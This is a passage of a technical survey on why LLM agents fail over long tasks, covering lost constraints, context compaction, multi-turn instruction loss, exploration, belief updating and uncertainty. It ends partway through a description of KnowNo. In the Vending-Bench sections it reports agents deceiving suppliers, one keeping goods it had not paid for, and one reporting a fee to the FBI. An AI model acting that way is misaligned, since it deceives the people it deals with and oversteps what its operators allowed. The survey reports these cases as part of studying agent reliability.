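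In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the model's time horizon without chain-of-thought was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the data contained too few hard tasks to locate the horizon. GPT-6 Astra got at least 98% right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed that the model would fail them all, which lowered the main estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about a minute and a half. The model solved only 31% of the sudokus.

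Meaningless filler also helped the model. Adding 500 counting numbers to the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. Lanham and colleagues found no gain from rows of dots in 2023, but that result no longer holds for every model. A model can now do some of the computation behind an answer while reading text that contains none of the reasoning.

The reply therefore holds for long derivations but is weaker for short decisions. METR's figure of up to 27 hours for agents that can reason and use tools is roughly 40 to 100 times GPT-6 Astra's horizon without reasoning, though the tasks differ. An agent could hardly complete a day's work without writing down intermediate results. But that work includes many small decisions, and a task like changing a flight takes a person only a few minutes. A model like GPT-6 Astra could often make such decisions without relying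 on the explanation it writes.

### Checking the booking as well as the plan

A convincing plan is weak evidence of a good run when failed runs often have convincing plans too. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an agent handles 90% of flight changes correctly, and a reviewer approves the written plan in 95% of the good runs and 60% of the bad ones. Approval then raises the probability of a good run only from 90% to about 93%. If a check of the ticket type, fare and card passed 95% of good runs but only 5% of bad ones, passing it would raise the probability from 90% to 99.4%.

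Even at Haiku's mismatch rate of 0.7%, an agent that made 100 independent decisions would fail to follow at least one of them about half the time. A scaffold can catch some of these cases by requiring the agent to state each decision in a fixed format and comparing it with the tool call. This would not catch a wrong decision that the agent carries out as stated. To catch that, software has to look up the ticket type itself and block a forbidden change before the payment goes through. Afterwards, it can compare the new booking and the charge with what the customer agreed to.

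## Losing track of goals, constraints and the state of the task

To check a finished booking against what the customer agreed to, an agent must still have a correct record of that agreement. During a long task, it has to keep track of the goal, the constraints, what it has already done and the current state of the task. A language model retains none of this between calls, so the scaffold has to supply it as text each time.

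The text can come from recent messages, summaries or saved notes. The context window, the most text a model can read at once, holds recent messages and tool results word for word. When it fills up, the scaffold either drops the oldest messages or has a model replace them with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Many agents can also write notes to a file or database and read them back later.

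Suppose the customer says at the start that the airline must charge a personal card, not the company card on file. The run can then go wrong in several ways:

- The instruction stays in the context, but forty search results and a discussion of luggage now follow it. The agent overlooks it and charges the card on file.
- The scaffold compacts the conversation to "Customer agreed to pay $40 for the 14:00 flight on 21 May". The payment times out, the agent tries again, and it charges the company card because the summary doesn't mention the other one.
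- The agent's notes still list a free seat that someone has since bought.

The second failure is the hardest for the agent to notice, because everything in the summary is true. A larger context window would make this failure less likely, but the agent could also overlook the instruction among the extra text.

### Making the same task longer

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON to study how failures change as tasks get longer. They started with short tasks on websites, on a computer's command line, in databases and with a simulated pair of robot arms, and lengthened them in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that even an ideal agent could not skip, such as a permission check before changing a file. Breadth extension joins k separate tasks into one, so that the smallest number of actions becomes

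H = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_k + ε,

where ε covers any extra work of coordination, such as checking that stacking one cube has not displaced another. For the web and command-line tests, they kept only starting tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. This ensures that the short versions are solvable, though an agent that solved a task once may still fail it the next time, so part of the first drop could be chance.

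GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet produced 3,132 trajectories, of which 36.3% succeeded. The success rate was 24.1% on the web, 36.9% in databases, 40.3% on the command line and 42.2% with the robot arms. These averages depend on how many long tasks each domain contained, so how the rate fell as tasks got longer is more informative. It fell sharply on the web after tasks were extended only very slightly, but on the command line and in databases the sharp drop came later.

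Success falls most steeply on the robot-arm tasks. As tasks grew longer across four lengths, the GPT-5 agent's success rate went from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4%, and Claude's from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. Independent errors cannot explain this drop, because an agent that completes each short task 92.6% of the time should complete four in a row 74% of the time. The parts of the task evidently interfere with one another. In one published example, the agent picks up a cube and then reaches for a second with the same gripper while still holding the first. The agent also has to write its whole plan before anything moves, so these failures have more to do with planning ahead than with memory.

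### Seven kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues sort failures into seven types, and consider the last three in this table mainly a problem of long tasks.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The agent misses a change or a failed action | The system refuses a command and the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | It misreads part of the request | It puts a block in the matching bowl when told to use a mismatching one |
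| False assumption | It treats a guess as a fact | It invents a database column |
| Planning error | It chooses the wrong steps or order | It deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Catastrophic forgetting | It ignores a constraint that is still in its context | It adds a "renewed" item to the cart after being told to buy only new ones |
| History error accumulation | It builds on an earlier mistake | It reuses a table that wrongly includes deleted records |
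| Memory limitation | It no longer has the information it needs | It loses the first figures in a long list while scrolling |

A language model acting as a judge labelled the 1,995 failed runs. Planning errors were the most common type in every domain, at 94.9% of failures with the robot arms, 79.3% in databases, 74.9% on the web and 36.7% on the command line. The command line had the most varied failures, with 25.9% from instructions, 17.3% from the environment and 15.1% from memory limitations. Memory limitations made up 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's, while Claude more often missed what was happening in the environment.

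Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and memory failures, especially catastrophic forgetting, come to dominate as tasks get longer. Their figures support the conclusion about planning errors much better than the one about memory. Forgetting and false assumptions together account for only 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's, and accumulated errors appear only on the command line, at 0.1%. They report that memory limitations, forgetting and false assumptions make up 27.5% of failures across the two models, but the separate figures are 20.8% for GPT-5-mini and 6.6% for Claude, which gives about 15% overall. They also don't break down the failure types by task length, so their figures can't show whether these failures become more common as tasks get longer.

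Some forgetting may be classified as another kind of error, since an agent that forgets a constraint will usually then choose a wrong step. In three of the published command-line examples, an agent working on something else suddenly starts counting the files in the system folder /etc, and in two of them it gives that count as its final answer. Wang and colleagues present one of these cases as accumulated error, but it could equally be classed as forgetting the goal.

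### How far to trust the labels

Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs, and their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.61. Agreement between the judge and one human was 0.84. Kappa corrects for the matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, the two experts chose the same label in about 73% of cases, or 29 of the 40, and the judge matched the human it was compared with in about 89%, or 36. With so few cases, the experts' true kappa could be from about 0.4 to 0.8.

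The judge reproduced one person's labels well, perhaps including that person's mistakes, so its higher figure does not mean it is more accurate than a second expert. Forty runs are also too few to test it on the rare types, some of which may not have occurred in those runs. The labels are good enough to show that planning errors are common, but not to tell whether forgetting causes 2% of failures or 5%.

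A developer also needs to know which step to fix. The worked examples in HORIZON mark a failure step, where the run first takes an irreversible wrong turn or enters a loop. In the flight change, the visible mistake is the charge to the company card, but the decisive one is the summary that left out the customer's instruction. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run vending machines, Business Arena traces an online shop's gains and losses to individual actions, and other tests score an agent's progress during the task. Tracing losses to actions would easily find the wrong charge, but it might miss the summary that led to it.

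A stricter test would be to rerun the task from the suspected step, several times with that step corrected and several times without the correction. Both sets of runs are needed because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Customers rarely state everything they want in their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested what happens when the details arrive over several turns. The study split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and database queries into pieces. In one example, the first message asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in every format, producing more than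 200,000 simulated conversations.

Models scored an average of 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received the original all at once. Rewording the instruction caused little of this drop, since models kept about 95% of their original performance when a single message contained all the pieces. Two turns were enough to lower scores in the two models tested for this.

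Laban and Hayashi compared repeated runs of the same instruction to separate best-case ability from variability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs. A model could often still do the task on a good run, but bad runs became much more common.

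The contrast is real, but it results partly from how aptitude and unreliability are measured. In four of the six kinds of task, an answer scores either 0 or 100. Over ten runs of such a task, a model could fall from ten successes to two and its aptitude would still be 100. But a fall from ten successes to eight is enough to raise its unreliability from 0 to 100.

The models tended to answer too early and guess at missing details, a kind of early commitment also seen in agents. They kept relying on these answers after new details contradicted them, and paid less attention to the middle turns than to the first and last. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for unfounded assumptions. Unreliability remained at around 30 points even with the temperature set to zero. The simulation may understate the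 problem, because the models could try several times and a conversation ended as soon as any answer was correct.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models misread what the user intends and have not lost any capability. Training results fit this view. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) had a model that saw the whole task at once teach a copy of itself that saw the task in pieces. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. The difficulty therefore does not seem to be inherent in conversation, although the same researchers report that leading models still performed worse over several turns than in a single turn in spring 2026.

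### Tasks with waiting times

Sometimes the state changes while the agent is doing something else. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated kitchen, where an efficient cook puts the patty on the stove and cuts the lettuce while the patty cooks. A ReAct agent using GPT-4o was allowed up to one and a half times the minimum number of steps. It completed 47% of the tasks that had no waiting times and 11% of those that did.

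Waiting explains only part of the difference. The tasks with waiting times were also longer, averaging 43 steps against about 30 for the others, though a closer comparison of similar recipes still found them harder. Their most common failure, at 53%, was breaking the rule that a station can hold only one item. These tasks use more kinds of station, so there are more chances to break it. In the tasks without waiting times, 36% of failures occurred when the agent understood the goal at first but misjudged it later, for instance by using an ingredient it was supposed to cut first.

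GPT-4o is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence about current agents. A more useful detail is that the agent did better, and cost less, when its context kept only the thought and action from the previous step. It didn't need the rest because the simulator gave it the current state of the kitchen at every step.

### Running a shop for months

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agents had to order stock by email, refill the machine and set prices. None of this is difficult, but a run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The context held only the latest 30,000 tokens, so the agents also had a notepad and two databases for longer-term memory.

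Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model failed in some of its runs.

The trouble usually began on the morning a supplier's email had given as the expected delivery date. The agent assumed the goods were already there, although they might arrive later in the day, and its attempt to refill the machine failed. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for other explanations. One Sonnet run declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. An o3-mini run began describing its tool calls in sentences instead of making them, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. In the delivery cases, the agent's error was recording a forecast as a fact without checking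 it, not forgetting information.

Backlund and Petersson also tested whether full context caused the breakdowns. The average day each model's memory filled had a correlation of only 0.167 with the average day its sales stopped. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input cannot be the whole explanation.

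That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation adds little support. It is based on nine models, and leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises it from 0.17 to 0.81. A full memory can also cause problems long after it fills up, because the scaffold then drops an old message for every new one. Sonnet's 51 days are evidence against the idea that the text had become too long to read, but the agent may still have lost something it needed.

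Agents have since improved much. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, delayed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 made $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline, so long runs do not inevitably cause the collapses seen in early 2025. Because the tools improved along with the models, the scores do not show how much each contributed.

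The score is the bank balance, so it shows that an agent pursued its goal for a year, but not that it respected any constraints. All three models in the later test deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

An agent can also act on a wrong idea of its situation without forgetting anything. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in November on a vending-machine benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recalled the benchmark's paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as parts of a test. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices, though the report does not establish that suspecting a test caused this.

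### What helps an agent keep track

Restating the requirements helps only partly. Laban and Hayashi tested this with GPT-4o on four kinds of task, where it scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 when the instructions arrived in pieces. Repeating all the pieces in one last message raised the lower score to 76.6, recovering about half the loss, while repeating them at every turn raised it to only 65.3. The model's earlier wrong answers remained in the context, which may be why neither method restored the full score. Laban and Hayashi consider the last-message version unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. But an irreversible action, such as charging a customer's card, can be identified before the agent takes it, so a scaffold could repeat the customer's requirements at that point.

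An accurate record of the current state was enough to correct Serval's counting agent, but it only partly helped Mouseli and Moayedi's file-archiving agent. This is probably because the counting agent only had to continue from a number, while the archiving agent had to work out from the record what it was allowed to do.

Shortening the context helped the kitchen agent but ruined Pai and Xian's MD5 calculation, which depended on the earlier reasoning. Compaction carries the same risk, because whoever writes the summary has to guess what will matter later. A larger window is not a reliable alternative. When Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of a GPT-4o mini agent between 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, the agents with more memory did worse. The test used a small model and five runs per setting, so newer models may well behave differently.

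Memory tools help only if the agent reads what it has written. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notepad every day but never retrieved one, although writing it may have helped the model think. Agents with little memory also used the tools about as much as those with more. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers and found that additional scaffolding does not consistently make agents more reliable.

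The scaffold can store some constraints outside the model's memory. If it saves the customer's choice of card in a field that the payment tool reads directly, a bad summary cannot change which card the airline charges. The agent still has to record the right card, and this works only for constraints that software can check, so a request for "a flight that isn't too early" has to stay in the text.

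## Acting and planning when the facts are uncertain

Even with a perfect record of everything it has seen, an agent may lack a fact it needs. Suppose the customer now wants to cancel the flight, and the agent isn't sure whether the fare is refundable. It could face three kinds of uncertainty:

- Hidden facts: the fare either is or isn't refundable, but the agent has not seen which.
- Chance outcomes: the payment system usually works, but the next payment may time out.
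- Unclear instructions: "a flight that isn't too early" could mean after eight or after ten.

An agent can't choose how to respond to uncertainty from a confidence score of 60% alone, because each kind of uncertainty calls for a different response. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recommend looking up a missing fact or handing the decision to someone else, asking the user when a request has several valid readings, and repeating or cross-checking a query when a tool is unreliable.

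### Keeping a belief up to date

The standard mathematical model for acting under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, the observations it might receive and the rewards. It also specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how likely each observation is in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

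Because the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, b, which gives each possible state a probability. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

On the right, b(s) is the old probability of state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a turns state s into state s′. Summing their product over all old states gives the predicted probability of s′ before the agent observes o. O(o | s′, a) is the chance of seeing o if s′ is the true state, so states that fit the observation gain probability. The factor η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

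Suppose the agent is 70% sure the fare is refundable and checks it with a tool that is right 90% of the time. Checking doesn't change the fare, so T has no effect. If the tool returns "refundable", the refundable state gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the non-refundable state gets 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the agent's belief that the fare is refundable rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 95%. If the tool returns "non-refundable", that belief falls to about 21%.

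T matters when the world changes by itself. If an agent is 90% sure that a seat is free, and there is a 20% chance that someone buys a free seat in the next hour, the agent should be only 72% sure an hour later, even if it has seen nothing new. An agent that relies on an old note about the seat skips this part of the update.

*PABU* (2026) describes the ideal belief as a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the next decision. Most language-model agents instead choose actions from the full text of the history. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), this makes them inconsistent, because two histories that justify the same belief can lead to different actions if their wording differs. It proposes a separate program that calculates the belief and passes only the resulting probabilities to the model. However, someone has to supply the transition and observation probabilities,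 T and O, which is feasible for a machine with known failure rates but much harder for what a customer means by "too early".

### When to ask

Suppose that cancelling a non-refundable ticket by mistake costs 100, and that asking costs 5 and always settles the question. If the agent is 70% sure that the fare is refundable, cancelling now has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so it should ask. In general, with probability p of being right, it should ask when

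(1 − p) · cost of a mistake > cost of asking.

With these costs, the agent should ask whenever p is below 95%. If it wrongly reports 97% confidence, it calculates that cancelling the ticket has an expected cost of 3, less than the 5 for asking, so it cancels. The comparison is correct, but the real expected cost is still 30, so the agent loses 25 on average compared with asking. Overconfidence has caused a planning error, which a longer chain-of-thought will not prevent unless it corrects the 97%. Underconfidence is also wasteful, because an agent that reports 90% when it should report 99% asks, at a cost of 5, to avoid an expected loss of 1.

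*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, could make this kind of decision. One of three boxes held a prize, and the model could either check a box or commit to one. Each check multiplied the final reward by a factor γ. The best policy is to commit to the most likely box if its probability of holding the prize is above γ, and otherwise to check it. When the prompt gave the starting probabilities and the model could reason first, it followed this policy in 94% of 100 games. With the probabilities but no reasoning, it did so in 20%.

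Without the probabilities, the reasoning model followed the best policy in only 23% of games. This is only weak evidence against the model's reasoning, because nobody can work out the best policy without them. The experiment is good evidence that chain-of-thought lets even a small model weigh costs against risks when it has the right probabilities.

Getting those numbers is harder. When the same model had to decide whether to look up the answer to a factual question, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. It answered only 23% of the questions correctly without looking anything up, so most of that gap must have been overconfidence. The researchers rescaled its stated confidence using its past results, which cut the gap to 3 points, but the average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. One possible reason is a limit of calibration that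 Lin and colleagues point out. A model that reported 23% for every question would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help it decide which questions to look up.

Reinforcement learning did not teach the model to weigh the penalties for different actions either. In a programming task, Ding and colleagues rewarded it for finding the right answer with few tests and few attempts at running its code. After training, it always tested first, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty. A model trained with estimated probabilities in its prompt changed its approach as the penalties changed, but its average reward was only slightly higher, at 0.268 compared with 0.259.

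### Agents with incomplete instructions

The calculation above assumes that the agent knows something is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LHAW* by removing details from tasks that agents could otherwise complete. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every complete version at least once in three attempts. With two details removed, it solved 39%, but it solved 81% when it could question a simulated user who knew those details. GPT-5.2's score rose from 40% to 77% in the same test.

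The initial drop occurred partly because the team chose many of the tasks after seeing agents fail them. The recovery is more informative because it shows that the agents could often ask useful questions, although GPT-5.2 asked too often and the Gemini models too rarely. Vague wording could be worse than missing wording, because a phrase like "the file" often led agents to guess confidently when leaving the detail out might have prompted them to ask.

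Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *AM-Bench*. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks and ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs. The last column of the table below gives the share of runs that finished the task and followed the rules.

| What the agent was told | Finished the work | Kept to the rules | Both |
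|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| No goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Key context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| No constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is harsh, because the agents never received the rules they were scored on. How often they asked for the missing information is more informative. Nobody answered their questions in these runs, so the team estimated the value of asking by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Agents with complete instructions succeed about three-quarters of the time, so the agents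 must have asked questions in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints.

An agent can see that a request has no goal, but it cannot detect an unstated constraint, such as a folder being off limits, from the request alone. The belief formula has the same weakness. A possibility the agent never considers has a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by new evidence. A developer who wants an agent to respect a constraint therefore has to state it or enforce it in software.

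The scaffold also affected how often agents asked for clarification. When instructions were incomplete, agents in one scaffold asked in 26.6% of runs, while agents in the other three asked in 8.5% to 10.7%. The average rate varied more between scaffolds than between models, so a developer can change how often an agent asks without changing the model.

Agents can ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 incomplete software tasks, warns that excess questions waste the user's effort and fill the context with irrelevant answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a model to choose better questions by rewarding it for information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. If four flights are equally likely to suit the customer, two in the morning and two in the afternoon, asking which half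 of the day they prefer yields 1 bit of information. Asking whether they want the 14:00 flight yields about 0.81 bits, because the answer will probably be no, which leaves three flights. However, information gain does not measure how serious a mistake would be. If the customer would be happy with any of the four flights, the agent does not need to ask.

### Exploring for information

Often nobody can answer an agent's question, so it has to find out by trying. Exploration means taking an action for what it will reveal, even if another action looks better now. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit tasks in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). These are the same kind of button-pressing game in which Schmied and colleagues later found a gap between what models know and what they do. In the harder version, one of five buttons paid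 out 60% of the time and the others 40%.

In more than 60% of 500-round runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never pressed it again. More rounds cannot fix this, because an agent learns nothing more about a button it no longer presses. In 100-round runs, adding chain-of-thought alone made no difference. With or without it, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of five out of ten runs.

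Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt combined a hint to explore, chain-of-thought, and a table of each button's average reward, calculated by ordinary software. In 40 longer runs with this prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half 3% of the time, compared with 12% when it saw the raw list of results. The models are long out of date and most settings had only ten or twenty runs, but the experiment established how to detect a failure to explore.

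*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) summarises later studies, which found that reasoning models explore more like people in simple bandit tasks but still struggle in complex environments. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that raising the temperature makes choices look more varied but leaves the underlying strategy unchanged.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with programs a few lines long. In one task, the model had 36 guesses to find the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. GPT-5 reached 85% of the maximum on average. A program that spread 80% of its guesses over the whole range and made the rest near the best point found so far reached 94%. In another task, which used a tree with tempting dead ends, GPT-5 scored 58% and a different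 simple program scored 94%.

GPT-5 ran without its reasoning mode, but reasoning might not have helped, since GPT-5-mini scored lower on all three tasks when it reasoned. The models did better when the researchers split the same budget between separate runs and kept the best result. The researchers had proved that splitting cannot help an ideal explorer, so the gain is good evidence that the models were settling too early. However, the tasks contain deliberate traps and are well suited to the simple programs.

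Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a laboratory in which an agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidate molecules. Each reading is slightly noisy, so a high one may be luck, and the agent has to choose between testing a new molecule and repeating a promising test. On an artificial set of candidates, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements on repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often chose a winner after a single reading. Two simple scripted strategies used 24% to 38%, and GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to them at 44%.

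All five models ended with slightly worse candidates than the simpler scripted strategy. From a starting value of 6.87, their final choices reached true values of 7.62 to 7.76, compared with 7.87 for the script. The differences were much larger on one set of real protein data, where DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.84, the script 6.09 and GPT-6.1 Sol 6.36. Karim and Keon tuned the script's rate of repeats after the runs, an advantage the models did not have. The models also had no tools, whereas a real agent could write and run such a script itself.

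A table of average readings barely changed how often the three over-testing models repeated tests, although a similar table had been essential for GPT-4 in 2024. A list of untried candidates helped all three, so they seem to have repeated tests mostly because they ran out of new ideas worth trying. This fits a finding in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), where reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their chains-of-thought, but the strength of this intention was almost unrelated to how much their actions explored. The paper describes this as a lack of ability, because the models acted on their intention but did so badly.

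Training can make a model explore more or less. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made small models try more buttons. But *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks made it discover less when left to explore freely. The share of important places, objects and states it found fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. The difference probably comes from the rewards. Trying more buttons earns more reward in a bandit, while most tasks reward going straight to the goal.

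### Tests against Bayes' rule

Finding evidence helps only if the agent then revises its beliefs by the right amount. Bayes' rule is the mathematically correct way to revise probabilities, so researchers can compare a model's revisions with it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures beliefs both from a model's internal activity and from what it writes. In the early rounds of a game, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the written ones did, but they followed it less closely as the game went on. An agent may therefore revise its beliefs poorly in long tasks even when it remembers all the evidence.

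Models also differ in how strongly they respond to evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models rated a scientific hypothesis as they read 16 pieces of evidence one after another. On average, Qwen3 with thinking turned off moved furthest towards the truth, and Claude Opus 5 moved least. The average shifts would take Qwen3 from 50% to about 73% and Claude from 50% to about 58%. The smaller shift may be reasonable, since a model that already knew some of the findings would have less to learn from them.

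*Martingale Score* (2025) offers a test that does not require knowing the right answer. If an agent is 70% sure now and expects to be 80% sure after thinking, it should already be 80% sure. An agent that follows Bayes' rule therefore cannot predict from its current belief which way it will revise that belief next. The test compares the belief at the start of a chain-of-thought with the belief at the end. If models that lean towards an answer reliably end up more confident in it, their reasoning is reinforcing the initial guess. This may be happening when an agent reasons from 70% to 97% confidence about the fare without looking anything up.

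Training can bring a model's belief updates closer to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) did this for flight recommendations. Forcing the trained model to update step by step lowered its accuracy by 28%, while forcing it to combine all the evidence at once lowered it by only 16%. The model therefore seems to work out its belief afresh from the whole text instead of carrying it from one step to the next. If so, evidence that the scaffold cuts from the context no longer affects the model's belief.

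Another approach is to have the model write down its belief. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule, in the questions it asks and in the belief it records before each action. In a word-guessing game, for example, the model lists the words that are still possible before it guesses. Later steps can use the written belief as they would use an intermediate result in arithmetic.

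### Chance outcomes and surprises

When actions can fail by chance, an agent has to judge whether a failure was random or means the plan is wrong. Suppose 2% of cards are invalid and always fail, while payments with valid cards fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. After one failure, the probability that the card is invalid is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17%, so trying again is reasonable, provided the first attempt charged nothing. After two independent failures, it is about 67%, and the agent should ask for another card. A fixed list of steps cannot express this, so the agent needs a plan that branches on what happens.

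*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that existing text-based benchmarks hide facts from the agent but make its actions predictable, so that "turn on lamp" always turns on the lamp. It therefore provides each task in a basic version and in one where actions have noisy effects. Its agent, InfoSeeker, gathers information about how the environment behaves before revising its plan. Even an ideal agent loses time to failed actions, so a lower score on the noisy version would not by itself prove bad planning. A fair test has to compare the agent with the best policy for the same noise.

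### From single steps to a whole run

An agent can't tell how likely a whole task is to succeed from its confidence in each step alone. Multiplying those confidences can give the wrong answer even when each one is right, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin example. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if a single coin toss lands heads and fail if it lands tails. The agent is right to be 50% confident in each step, but the product is 25%, while the whole task succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, 50% is still right for each step, but the task never succeeds.

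In the six-step flight change, multiplying 95% confidence in each step gives about a 74% chance that the whole change succeeds, assuming the steps fail independently. If every failure came from opening the wrong booking, all six steps would fail together and the chance would be 95%. If no two steps ever failed in the same run, it would be 70%. Confidence in each step is 95% in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The 74% figure also assumes that the agent never repairs a failed step.

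Some newer methods score the whole trajectory instead. SAUP, a method from 2025, gives step n an uncertainty Uₙ and a weight Wₙ for how much the situation makes it matter, then calculates

U = √((1/N) · Σ (Wₙ Uₙ)²),

where N is the number of steps. Squaring makes one very uncertain step count for more. With equal weights, uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.37, but the formula gives 0.53. *UProp* (2025) separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty the step inherits from earlier decisions. An agent may be quite sure which fare to choose for a booking but unsure whether it opened the right booking.

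According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), SAUP was up to 20% better at ranking successful runs above failed ones than looking only at the last step. But SAUP and UProp need token probabilities, repeated samples or labelled runs, which developers who use closed models often lack. A less demanding method adds the agent's stated confidence and its explanation to the history so that later steps can take earlier doubts into account, but this helps only if the stated confidence is at least somewhat reliable.

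The evidence for these methods is mixed. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tried versions of SAUP's formula in 15 combinations of models and tasks, and none beat the best simple score in each combination. This comparison is demanding because it picks the best simple score with hindsight, and according to the paper, its versions do not test the original SAUP. Lin and colleagues measured confidence at several points during runs of up to 50 steps with four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging across all points also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, when an agent is often closest to an irreversible action.

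### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which one if a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are both on the counter. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. It avoids multiplying confidence scores and does not require the model to be well calibrated.

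The developers first calibrate the system:

1. They collect 400 example situations. In each, a language model proposes four possible actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability, and a person marks the correct one.
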